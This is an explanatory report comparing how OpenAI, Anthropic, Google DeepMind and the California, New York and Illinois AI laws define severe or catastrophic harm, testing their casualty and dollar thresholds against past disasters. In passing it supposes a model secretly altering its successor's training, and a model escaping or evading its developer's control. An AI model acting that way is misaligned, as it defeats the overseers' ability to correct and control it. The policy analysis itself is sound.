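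The manipulation level covers persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the level five months later, in September. Google DeepMind acknowledges that harm from manipulation would arrive more slowly than harm from its other misuse categories and that society has ways to defend itself. It therefore advises against security measures that would greatly slow innovation, but it keeps the level. It can do so because, unlike OpenAI, it doesn't require a tracked risk to be instantaneous or irremediable, rather than because it defines severe harm without a figure.

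### The line between significant and severe

Google DeepMind introduced the tracked levels in version 3.1. In a note added to their post in April 2026, Flynn and colleagues said the levels would help the company spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". So far only weapons and misalignment have a tracked level, so the framework has no tier below severe for hacking and manipulation.

According to the glossary, models may pose a heightened risk of "severe harm" at the critical levels and of "significant but not severe levels of harm" at the tracked levels. The glossary does not define "severe" or "significant", and the framework has no casualty or dollar figure for either.

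Google DeepMind's framework sets out four steps for critical levels that it doesn't require for tracked levels. When a model reaches a critical level, the company requires a safety case showing that staff have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. It recommends a specific level of security for the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work, which a thief could copy). It sets earlier "alert thresholds" so that a model doesn't reach a critical level unnoticed between tests. It also aims to share information with governments if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. At a tracked level, staff still have to assess the remaining risk and judge it acceptable before an external release.

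A GovAI researcher, giving a personal view in the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objected that Google DeepMind doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. On the researcher's reading, the tracked level for weapons applies to significant harm, the critical level applies to severe harm, and the two levels are otherwise the same. The researcher wants future versions of the framework to explain the difference.

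The two definitions differ a little more than the researcher acknowledges. The critical level concerns additional expected harm, while the tracked level concerns a "material risk" of attacks. This difference makes the line between the levels harder to find, because the framework doesn't define "material" either. If a model could help a small group carry out a nerve-gas attack that killed 300 people, nobody outside Google could tell from the framework which level the model had reached.

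The researcher still considers version 3.1 an improvement, mainly because it adds a lower tier, the tracked levels, even though that tier's upper limit is vague. Under earlier versions, the required safeguards depended mostly on severe harm, so a model that posed a lesser danger could go without them. The researcher also welcomes Google DeepMind's apparent decision not to write a separate compliance framework.

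Google DeepMind's staff do attempt numerical estimates. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, one of its most capable models at the time, the company says they look for scenarios in which the model could give attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. They estimate the harm in each scenario from published research, case studies, surveys of experts and their own judgement. The company calls these estimates "highly uncertain", because there is little historical or experimental data, and uses them as a rough guide to which scenarios deserve attention first. Its explanation of the method includes no death toll or sum of money at which harm becomes severe. Staff presumably decide what counts as severe when they select the scenarios.

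### Whether words or figures work better

Some of the harms in these frameworks would be very hard to quantify. If a model secretly altered the training of its successor, nobody would die immediately. To compare the sabotage with a threshold of thousands of deaths, Anthropic's staff would have to estimate how much it raised the chance of a later disaster and how many people that disaster would kill, and the result would mostly reflect their assumptions. A sudden shift in the balance of power between countries raises the same difficulty. OpenAI has a numerical threshold but doesn't estimate deaths or losses for AI self-improvement, the category where it faces this problem.

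Numbers can also be less clear than they look. Anthropic has defined its threshold for automated research in several ways, all more precise than anything it has written about harm. In version 3.0, the threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. Staff then asked whether the threshold would be met if AI dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress unchanged. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that it would not, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

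These are good reasons to leave room for judgement, but the people exercising it work for the company that is preparing to release the model. Williams and Freund describe how, under Anthropic's older policy, the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the old thresholds for automated research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

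A numerical threshold would let outsiders check a developer's decisions. Suppose Google DeepMind published a scenario with an estimated 800 deaths and treated it as significant. If it had set the threshold at 1,000, a critic could confirm that it had followed its own rule and argue separately that 1,000 was too high. Without a threshold, the critic could only dispute what "significant" means. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like, and it thinks third parties should eventually decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Those third parties would need some way to tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "catastrophe."

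A stated scale also makes changes easier to notice. The February and July versions of Anthropic's policy both refer to COVID-19, so readers can see that Anthropic lowered the harm required for novel weapons. It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic's general idea of catastrophe changed between 2023 and 2026, or only its wording.

Although OpenAI defines severe harm with a figure, outsiders can't use it to check the company's release decisions, because OpenAI publishes neither a probability of such harm nor the highest probability it would accept.

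Secrecy is a weak reason for a company to leave out the number of deaths it considers severe, because knowing that number would not help an attacker. It does make sense for Anthropic to restrict its list of worrying weapons capabilities, which could help one.

A framework can also use both words and figures. In version 1.0, Anthropic defined catastrophe in words and gave the figures as examples, so the definition could also cover harms that can't be counted. Google DeepMind could likewise add examples to its wording without claiming any precision, for instance by naming one past disaster it would call significant and another it would call severe.

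## Casualty and dollar figures in state laws

California, New York and Illinois now use the same figures in their definitions of "catastrophic risk": more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. California settled on this wording in September 2025, and the other two states copied it almost word for word.

A risk must also meet several other conditions, and some of these exclude more than the figures do.

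### The risk and the developer's part in it

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of certain harms. Because the definition concerns a risk, it can apply before anyone gets hurt. SB 53's list of definitions doesn't include "foreseeable" or "material", and the law sets no minimum probability. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. A developer that estimated a one-in-100,000 chance of an attack killing 10,000 people would have to judge whether that risk was material.

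The risk must arise from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Deployment means making the model available to outsiders, unless the main purpose is to develop or test it. The other three words cover models that only the company can use, so a developer can't avoid the definition by keeping a dangerous model private. For example, a model might escape its developer's control during training, or thieves might copy its weights from the company's servers.

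The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but it doesn't have to be the main cause. If a terrorist released a pathogen made with a model's help, the terrorist would be the more direct cause of the deaths, but the developer could still have contributed materially. Anthropic's 2023 policy was narrower, counting only damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise. SB 53 has no such test, although it excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

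### Counting people and property

SB 53's casualty threshold is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", which means at least 51. The natural reading is that deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough.

The law doesn't define "serious injury". Because the legislature wrote "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" in other provisions, a lawyer could argue that "serious injury" includes severe psychological harm, though a court might well reject that argument.

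Summaries of the law often leave out injuries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill for a hearing on 11 September, gives the full definition, but its synopsis refers to "more than 50 deaths". CSIS also describes the state thresholds in terms of deaths. The omission matters because a chemical attack can injure many more people than it kills.

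The dollar figure is for "damage to, or loss of, property", whether tangible or intangible. Ruined buildings, stolen money and destroyed data could count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. OpenAI's definition refers more broadly to "economic damage". If a cyberattack closed a region's ports for a month, the lost sales and wages would be economic damage, but probably not property damage. Because OpenAI can count such losses, the practical gap between its dollar threshold and California's is smaller than the numerical gap, especially for attacks that mainly disrupt business.

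A risk needs to reach only one of the two figures, and the law provides no way to combine them. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million in property would fall short of both.

The definition doesn't adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $744 million in today's money, so the threshold would gradually become easier to reach. The California Department of Technology's annual review may not address this, because the law directs it to consider only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The agencies in charge of the New York and Illinois laws will be able to recommend changes to any part of those laws, including the figures.

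### A single incident

The harm must arise "from a single incident". The Assembly committee applied this phrase to both casualties and property damage, although it comes directly after the property figure in the statute and could be read as covering only property. The committee's reading is more sensible, because the list of dangerous conduct is attached to the same phrase. If the phrase covered only property, any 51 deaths to which a frontier model materially contributed could count, whatever the model had done.

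SB 53 doesn't define "incident" either. The release of one pathogen is probably a single incident even if people keep dying for a year. Malware that disables 300 hospitals on the same morning probably is too. It's much less clear whether thousands of thefts by copies of the same model over several months would be one incident or thousands.

### What the model must do

The figures apply only if the incident involves a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

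- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under this list, a model's expert help with a weapon is enough, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose criminals used a model to write the code for an attack on a hospital network, directed the model at every step, and caused 60 deaths. The attack wouldn't fit the second category, and it would fit the third only if the model had evaded someone's control. If the same criminals had killed 60 people with a nerve agent made with the model's expert help, the deaths would count.

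Kodama and Chen read the law the same way and list "autonomous cyberattacks" among the risks it covers. However, the legislature expressed concern in the act's opening findings about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", which would include attacks directed by people. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is also broader, because it covers models that remove obstacles for human hackers.

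Most accidents would fall outside the definition too. If a hospital's AI system miscalculated drug doses and 60 patients died, it would be hard to call this murder or assault, because those crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. The system also wouldn't have evaded anyone's control. The law's test is what crime a human would have committed by doing the same thing, but it doesn't specify what intentions to attribute to that human.

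The Assembly committee justified the list by arguing that each item would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. It was following the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group had advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. This reasoning works for biological weapons and sophisticated hacking, but it is less convincing for assault and theft, which have never required an expert. It also doesn't help explain the casualty or dollar figures.

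### How California's figures changed

California's legislators initially did not specify how many casualties were required, and they set the dollar figure at half its present level. The table shows the main versions in chronological order.

| Text | Term | Casualties | Dollars | Single-incident rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | None | Vetoed September 2024 |
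| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | None | Signed December 2025, since replaced |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Replaced by September 2025 text |
| California SB 53, as enacted | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident | In force since 1 January 2026 |
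| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, as signed in July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

An early version of SB 1047, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, used the term "hazardous capability", which covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing things on its own that would be crimes if a person did them. The harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. SB 53 makes no such comparison, except in its exclusion for publicly available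 information.

By the time SB 1047 passed, its sponsors had changed the term to "critical harm". They had also made mass casualties an alternative to the $500 million threshold outside the weapons category, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill still gave no number for "mass casualties", even though it would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's legislators adopted an exact casualty figure only in SB 53, which contains no such prohibition.

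The figures don't seem to have caused the veto. In the passages of Newsom's message that the Assembly committee quoted, he criticised the bill's focus on large models and its disregard for how people would use them, but not the $500 million threshold or the vagueness of "mass casualties".

By the summer of 2025, SB 53 had a casualty figure twice the present one. An earlier analysis, also titled California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) and written for a hearing on 16 July, describes a threshold of more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion. The casualty figure had fallen to 50 by the version of 5 September, when Assembly amendments turned the bill into the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, according to California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

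The rest of the definition changed between July and September as well, mostly in the opposite direction. Halving the casualty figure made the definition broader, but at least four other changes made it narrower:

- The July draft allowed harm to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted law keeps only "single incident".
- The draft covered models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted law requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight.
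- The draft covered other crimes committed with "limited human intervention". The enacted law again requires that there be no meaningful oversight.
- The draft included any "serious or violent felony", as well as extortion and theft. The enacted law names murder, assault, extortion and theft, which leaves out arson, for example.

The effect of these changes depends on how the harm is distributed. A single autonomous attack that killed 80 people would have fallen short of the July threshold but would meet the September one. Four attacks in one campaign, each killing 40 people, could have qualified under the July wording because the total was 160. Under the enacted law, they would count only if a court treated the campaign as one incident. The same problem arises with money. If a model carried out 200,000 thefts of $6,000 each, the total would be $1.2 billion, which would have been enough under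 the July wording if the thefts formed one scheme.

The Assembly committee described the September amendments as a way to narrow the bill and address its opponents' concerns. That description fits the changes as a whole, despite the lower casualty figure.

### Missing reasons for 50, 100 and $1 billion

Neither committee analysis gives a reason for choosing 50 people, 100 people or $1 billion. The July analysis comes closest, saying that the "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". This explains why the committee wanted a high figure, but 200 people or $5 billion would also have been high.

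The committee dropped the remark from its September analysis. That analysis listed 13 ways amendments had narrowed the bill, including changes to penalties and audits, but didn't mention the reduction from 100 people to 50. The legislature's findings in the act don't explain the figures either.

The committee gave a source or benchmark for some of the bill's numbers, but not for the casualty figure. In July it noted that a proposed revenue threshold of $100 million matched one that Anthropic had recently suggested. It also noted that the bill's threshold for computing power was ten times the European Union's.

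The figures of 100 people and $1 billion may have come from New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act, with almost the same figures, shortly before the California committee wrote its July analysis. The committee compared the two bills and noted that they defined the relevant risks similarly. This suggests a common source but doesn't explain why anyone chose those numbers.

The original thresholds of 100 casualties and $1 billion work out to $10 million per casualty. US federal agencies use values of roughly that size, or somewhat higher, for preventing one death when they weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation, but this match is probably a coincidence rather than the reason for the figures. The agencies' values are for deaths, whereas the bills also counted serious injuries, and California later cut the casualty figure without changing the dollar figure, which raised the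 ratio to $20 million per casualty in the enacted law. On the lowest reading of OpenAI's definition, with 2,000 casualties and $200 billion, the ratio is $100 million.

The reduction to 50 might have been a concession in return for the narrower single-incident rule. Both changes appeared in the September version, but the committee didn't describe them as a trade.

The lack of an explanation probably matters less for planning than for counting victims after a disaster. A developer studying whether its model could help someone release a dangerous pathogen usually considers attacks that could kill far more than 100 people, so its assessment would be much the same whether the threshold was 50 or 100. But if an attack killed 70 people, the choice of threshold would determine whether the casualties alone were enough to meet the law's definition.

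### New York's two definitions

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in "damages to rights in money or property" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). 100 casualties would have been enough, whereas California's July draft required 101.

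This version had no single-incident rule, so the definition didn't prevent the state from adding up casualties from several events. It also covered a wider range of crimes than California's enacted law. A model's conduct without meaningful human intervention could meet the definition if it would be any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including a reckless killing that doesn't amount to murder.

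The June text was harder to satisfy in other respects. It covered harm that a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model "caused or materially enabled", but it did not mention development. It had no separate category for a model that evaded control. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

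These conditions would have mattered most for biological weapons, the misuse risk that developers discuss most often. A company might foresee that a terrorist could misuse its model and still argue that an attack was not a probable consequence of releasing it. Under California's wording, the state would need to show only that the risk was foreseeable and material, and that the company's activity would materially contribute to the harm.

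Like SB 1047, the June text also prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. City & State (2025) reported that Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to California's SB 53, and that the final agreement used that law as its base, with a few changes to strengthen it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its entire text. Assembly member Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, negotiated a compromise that kept several of New York's own provisions.

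Two definitions have been in circulation because New York has an unusual procedure for such agreements. The governor signs the bill the legislature originally passed, and legislators then pass a separate bill with the agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amending bill, S 8828, on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

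The amending bill repealed and replaced the original article. The definition of catastrophic risk in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's figures, single-incident rule and three kinds of conduct. The new article omits the prohibition on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the two states use the same definition.

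The New York definition that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires more than 50 casualties. Sources that give the figure as 100 are describing the earlier text. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, for example, correctly reports the figure in the June bill. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* distinguishes the two versions by calling them the "Signed Act" and the "Amended Act".

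New York lowered its casualty threshold from 100 to 50, but this is weak evidence that its legislators considered 50 a better threshold. They adopted the figure along with much more text from California's law, and their negotiations seem to have been about which of New York's other provisions to keep.

### Illinois and the pending bills

Illinois used the same figures without a comparable rewrite. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled in significant part on the Californian and New York laws. The definition in the official text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches California's in its figures, single-incident rule and three kinds of conduct. An earlier General Assembly version of the bill already had this wording, so the figures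 didn't change in the later stages.

Identical definitions could still produce different results, because each state has its own criminal law. In California, an attempt to injure someone can be assault even if it fails, while New York generally requires an actual injury. This difference would rarely matter in a case with more than 50 casualties. Courts in the three states could more easily disagree about when a series of attacks counts as a "single incident", which none of the three definitions specifies.

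Two other bills, Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630, were still under discussion when CSIS completed its comparison in June 2026, and Michigan's was not close to final approval. According to CSIS, casualty thresholds in current state bills range from 50 to 100 deaths, with a common dollar threshold of more than $1 billion. California, New York and Illinois all now use 50 deaths, so the figure of 100 must come from one of the pending bills or from New York's superseded text.

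## What each figure counts, tested on past disasters

The three states share one definition, so a single comparison with SB 53 covers them all. Among the developers, only OpenAI's definition can be compared numerically. Past disasters are more useful for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which give no number, because a reader can still ask whether a known event would count.

### How far apart the figures are

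OpenAI's threshold is "thousands" of people or "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Those plurals start at 2,000 people and $200 billion. They probably end at about 9,000 people and $900 billion, since most writers would call anything much bigger "tens of thousands" or "a trillion".

| | SB 53 | OpenAI, lowest reading | OpenAI, highest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 50 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
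| Dollars | $1 billion | $200 billion | $900 billion |
| Casualties as a multiple of SB 53 | 1 | 40 | 180 |
| Dollars as a multiple of SB 53 | 1 | 200 | 900 |
| Dollars per casualty | $20 million | $100 million | $100 million |

The multiples of 40 and 200 are therefore the smallest that OpenAI's wording allows. (SB 53 requires more than 50 casualties, so the exact casualty multiple is 2,000 divided by 51, or about 39.) On this lowest reading, the dollar multiple is five times the casualty multiple.

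The gap between the two dollar thresholds is narrower in practice, because OpenAI counts all economic damage and California counts only damage to property. Suppose a tenth of the losses from a typical cyberattack were damage to property and the rest were lost business. An attack would then have to cause $10 billion in total losses to reach California's threshold, and OpenAI's would be 20 times higher instead of 200. OpenAI's threshold would still roughly equal the damage from Hurricane Katrina, the costliest storm in US history, which was about $200 billion at today's prices.

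### Dollars per casualty and the value of a statistical life

Dividing each dollar figure by its casualty figure gives $20 million per person for SB 53 and $100 million for OpenAI. These ratios look comparable to the US government's value of a statistical life, though they may not be the price each document puts on a life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives the health department's central estimate as $14.1 million. SB 53's ratio is about 1.4 times the transport department's value, and OpenAI's is about seven times.

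The government's number measures what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it with a group of 100,000 people. If a policy lowered each person's risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, one fewer of them would die, on average. If they would pay an average of $100 each for that policy, the total of $10 million is the value of one statistical life. EPA stresses that this value isn't what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

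In SB 53 and OpenAI's definition, the casualty and dollar figures are alternatives that an event can't combine, so the ratio between them isn't a price on a life. If SB 53's ratio of $20 million per casualty were a price, an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million in property would come to $1.7 billion (40 × $20 million, plus $900 million), well over the law's $1 billion threshold. In fact, the attack would meet neither the casualty threshold nor the dollar threshold. Both definitions also give a serious or grave injury the same weight as a death, which would make no sense if the ratios were prices.

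OpenAI's ratio also depends on how one reads "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. With 9,000 people and $200 billion, it would be about $22 million per person, and with 2,000 people and $900 billion, it would be $450 million. The difference between these results doesn't reflect different views of the value of life.

The ratio does show which threshold an event is likely to reach first. Under SB 53, an event will reach the casualty figure first if it does less than about $20 million in property damage per casualty, and the dollar figure first if it does more. For OpenAI, the dividing line is about $100 million of economic damage per casualty. Pathogens and nerve agents fall far below both lines and most cyberattacks far above them, so in practice the casualty figures mainly matter for weapons and the dollar figures for hacking.

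The comparison with the federal value will also change over time, because California's figures don't rise with prices. The transport department raised the federal value from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, or about 3.5% a year, in line with prices and real incomes. If that trend continued, the value would reach $20 million in about 2035.

### The definitions side by side

The figures are only one of five respects in which the definitions differ.

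| | SB 53, New York and Illinois | OpenAI | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Thousands dead or gravely injured | No number; COVID-19 as a benchmark for novel weapons | No number |
| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No number | No number |
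| Several events | Single incident only | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| The model's part | Material contribution | An outcome that was out of reach with the tools of 2021 | For novel weapons, work that would need rare specialists with the models of 2023 | Harm added to a world without generative AI |
| Probability | "Foreseeable and material" | No number | No number | Part of "expected harm", with no cut-off |

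**People.** "Grave" is probably stricter than "serious". A badly broken leg is a serious injury, but few people would call it grave unless it threatened the victim's life or caused lasting disability. Neither OpenAI nor the California legislature defines its word, so the difference could decide cases where an attack injures many people but kills few.

The definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the Illinois General Assembly copied the exclusion. If US forces lawfully used a frontier model in a strike that killed 200 people, those deaths would not count under either state's definition. OpenAI's definition has no such exception, but 200 deaths would be too few to meet it.

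Economic damage can mean destroyed property, lost output or a fall in share prices. SB 53 covers destroyed property and excludes falls in share prices. OpenAI's wording seems to cover destroyed property and lost output, and it doesn't exclude falls in share prices. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in a day, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Read literally, OpenAI's definition might make that release a severe harm. OpenAI surely doesn't intend this, and it could exclude such losses in one sentence, as California's legislators did.

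**Several events.** The Preparedness Framework also suggests that OpenAI would add up smaller harms. Its description of models that could survive and copy themselves refers to illegal activities that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". If many crimes can together amount to severe harm there, they probably can elsewhere in the same document.

A single-incident rule can matter more than the size of the threshold. A model that contributed to one death a day in unrelated incidents would contribute to 3,650 deaths in ten years. OpenAI could count that total, though harm this gradual might not meet its separate requirement that harm be immediate or beyond remedy. Under SB 53 the total would be irrelevant, because no incident would involve more than one death.

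Measuring material contribution and measuring added harm can give different death counts for the same attack. Imagine a group that could have killed 45 people with a crude chemical weapon, but killed 60 because a model gave it expert help. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind compares the outcome with a baseline without generative AI, so the added harm is 15 deaths. SB 53 is most naturally read as counting all 60 deaths, because the model materially contributed to the incident, so the attack passes the threshold. A defence lawyer would reply that the model contributed to only 15 of the deaths, but that argument is weaker than it would be under a test of causation, because a contribution can be material even if some of the deaths would have happened without it.

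SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding information that is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website as the other source, but not a rival's chatbot. Google DeepMind's staff may take rival models into account, so the risk they attribute to their own models could shrink as dangerous models become more common, which would not happen under California's exclusion.

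None of the four definitions includes a minimum probability of harm. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, but it publishes no threshold for unacceptable risk.

California and Google DeepMind also treat size and probability differently. SB 53 tests them separately. A 90% chance of an attack that kills 45 people can never be a catastrophic risk under the law, because 45 deaths are too few. An attack that kills 5,000 is large enough, and a 1% chance of it might well be material. Read literally, Google DeepMind's "expected harm" would make the two attacks about equally bad, because the expected number of deaths is 40.5 for the first and 50 for the second. California's approach is easier to apply after a disaster, when the number of victims is known but the earlier probability is still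 a matter of opinion.

### Five disasters

The results below assume that an AI model had contributed materially to each event. They depend only on the scale of the harm, not on SB 53's list of what the model must have done. The last two rows are invented cases.

| Case | SB 53, New York and Illinois | OpenAI | Anthropic, plain meaning of "catastrophic" | Google DeepMind, "severe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
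| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | Meets, because injuries count | Fails | Probably fails | Unclear |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Meets on both figures | Meets on casualties | Unclear | Probably meets |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Probably meets on property | Fails | Probably fails | Unclear |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Unclear | Fails | Probably fails | Unclear |
| COVID-19 | Meets on casualties | Meets on both figures | Meets | Meets |
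| Small frauds totalling $1.2 billion | Unclear, probably fails | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Lasting loss of control, no deaths | Possible risk, but no qualifying harm yet | No qualifying harm yet | Probably meets | Unclear |

The Tokyo attack is the hardest case to classify. On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on five subway trains. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth victim died of her injuries in 2020. Hospitals saw about 5,500 patients. In the commonly cited tally, 17 of them were critically ill, 37 severely ill and 984 moderately ill, mostly with eye problems.

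The critical and severe patients total 54, just over California's threshold. Adding the dead brings the total to at most 68, since some of them may already be among the 54. A threshold of more than 50 deaths would have excluded the attack by a wide margin.

The earlier threshold of about 100 casualties would also have excluded the chemical attack, unless some of the moderately ill patients also had serious injuries. California's legislators brought the attack within the definition by halving that figure.

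The attack falls short of OpenAI's threshold. Even if all 984 moderately ill patients had suffered grave injuries, the total would be about 1,050, roughly half of the lowest reading of "thousands". But Aum's sarin was impure, and a purer batch would probably have killed many more people. A developer assessing whether its model could help a group like Aum would have to consider what the cult might have done with better chemistry, which could easily reach OpenAI's threshold.

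The September 11 attacks killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers, and injured thousands more, which is enough to meet OpenAI's casualty threshold. On money alone, they would probably fall short of OpenAI's definition. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated property damage and clean-up costs in the city at $21.6 billion, more than 21 times California's figure but about a ninth of $200 billion. Broader estimates, which include the cost of later wars and security measures, easily pass $200 billion, but much of that was spending that governments chose. The attacks caused about $7 million in property damage for each death, well below both crossover points, so they would reach each casualty threshold before the corresponding damage threshold.

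The September 11 attacks also led to a well-known legal dispute about what counts as a single event. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center had insurance of about $3.5 billion per "occurrence" and argued that two planes hitting two towers were two occurrences. In 2004, juries decided that the attack was one occurrence for some of the insurers and two for others, largely because the policies had different wording. This distinction would not matter under SB 53, since the destruction of each tower far exceeded both thresholds. But courts took years to decide how to count two crashes 17 minutes apart, so they will not find it easy to decide how many events an AI model has caused by acting across thousands of computers.

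The NotPetya malware caused no confirmed deaths, so it is a useful test of the money thresholds. Russian military hackers released it in June 2017 through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread around the world, permanently scrambling the data on the computers it infected. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

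Nobody has published a clear breakdown of the $10 billion into ruined property and lost business. Because SB 53 covers intangible property, wiped data should count as well as unusable machines, and together they would need to make up only a little more than a tenth of the total to meet California's definition. NotPetya probably does meet it, since the drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, although such policies often cover lost business too. The $10 billion total is only a twentieth of $200 billion, so NotPetya falls far short of OpenAI's definition.

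The CrowdStrike outage is harder to classify because almost everything that failed could be repaired. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, but the computers and most of their data survived, and technicians could usually fix a machine by deleting one file.

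Lost ticket sales are not damage to property. A computer that won't start may or may not count as "damaged" if the fix takes fifteen minutes. If it does, and if repair costs are a fair measure of the damage, an average of about $118 per machine, perhaps an hour or two of a technician's time, would bring the total to $1 billion. If a court required lasting damage, the outage would probably fall well short of that total, despite its great cost to the economy. The classification doesn't matter under OpenAI's framework, because even several times $5.4 billion would be far below $200 billion.

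COVID-19 meets every definition that can be tested. Countries have reported more than 7 million confirmed deaths to the World Health Organization, which estimated that the true toll for 2020 and 2021 alone was about 15 million. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. The confirmed deaths are 3,500 times OpenAI's lowest casualty figure, and the projected loss is 69 times its lowest dollar figure.

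Even so, the pandemic shows how narrow California's dollar test is. Very little of the $13.8 trillion was damage to property, so the largest economic shock in decades might not qualify under SB 53 on money alone. A pandemic would still qualify under the casualty test, but the gap would matter for an AI-caused disaster that stopped people from working without injuring them or damaging property.

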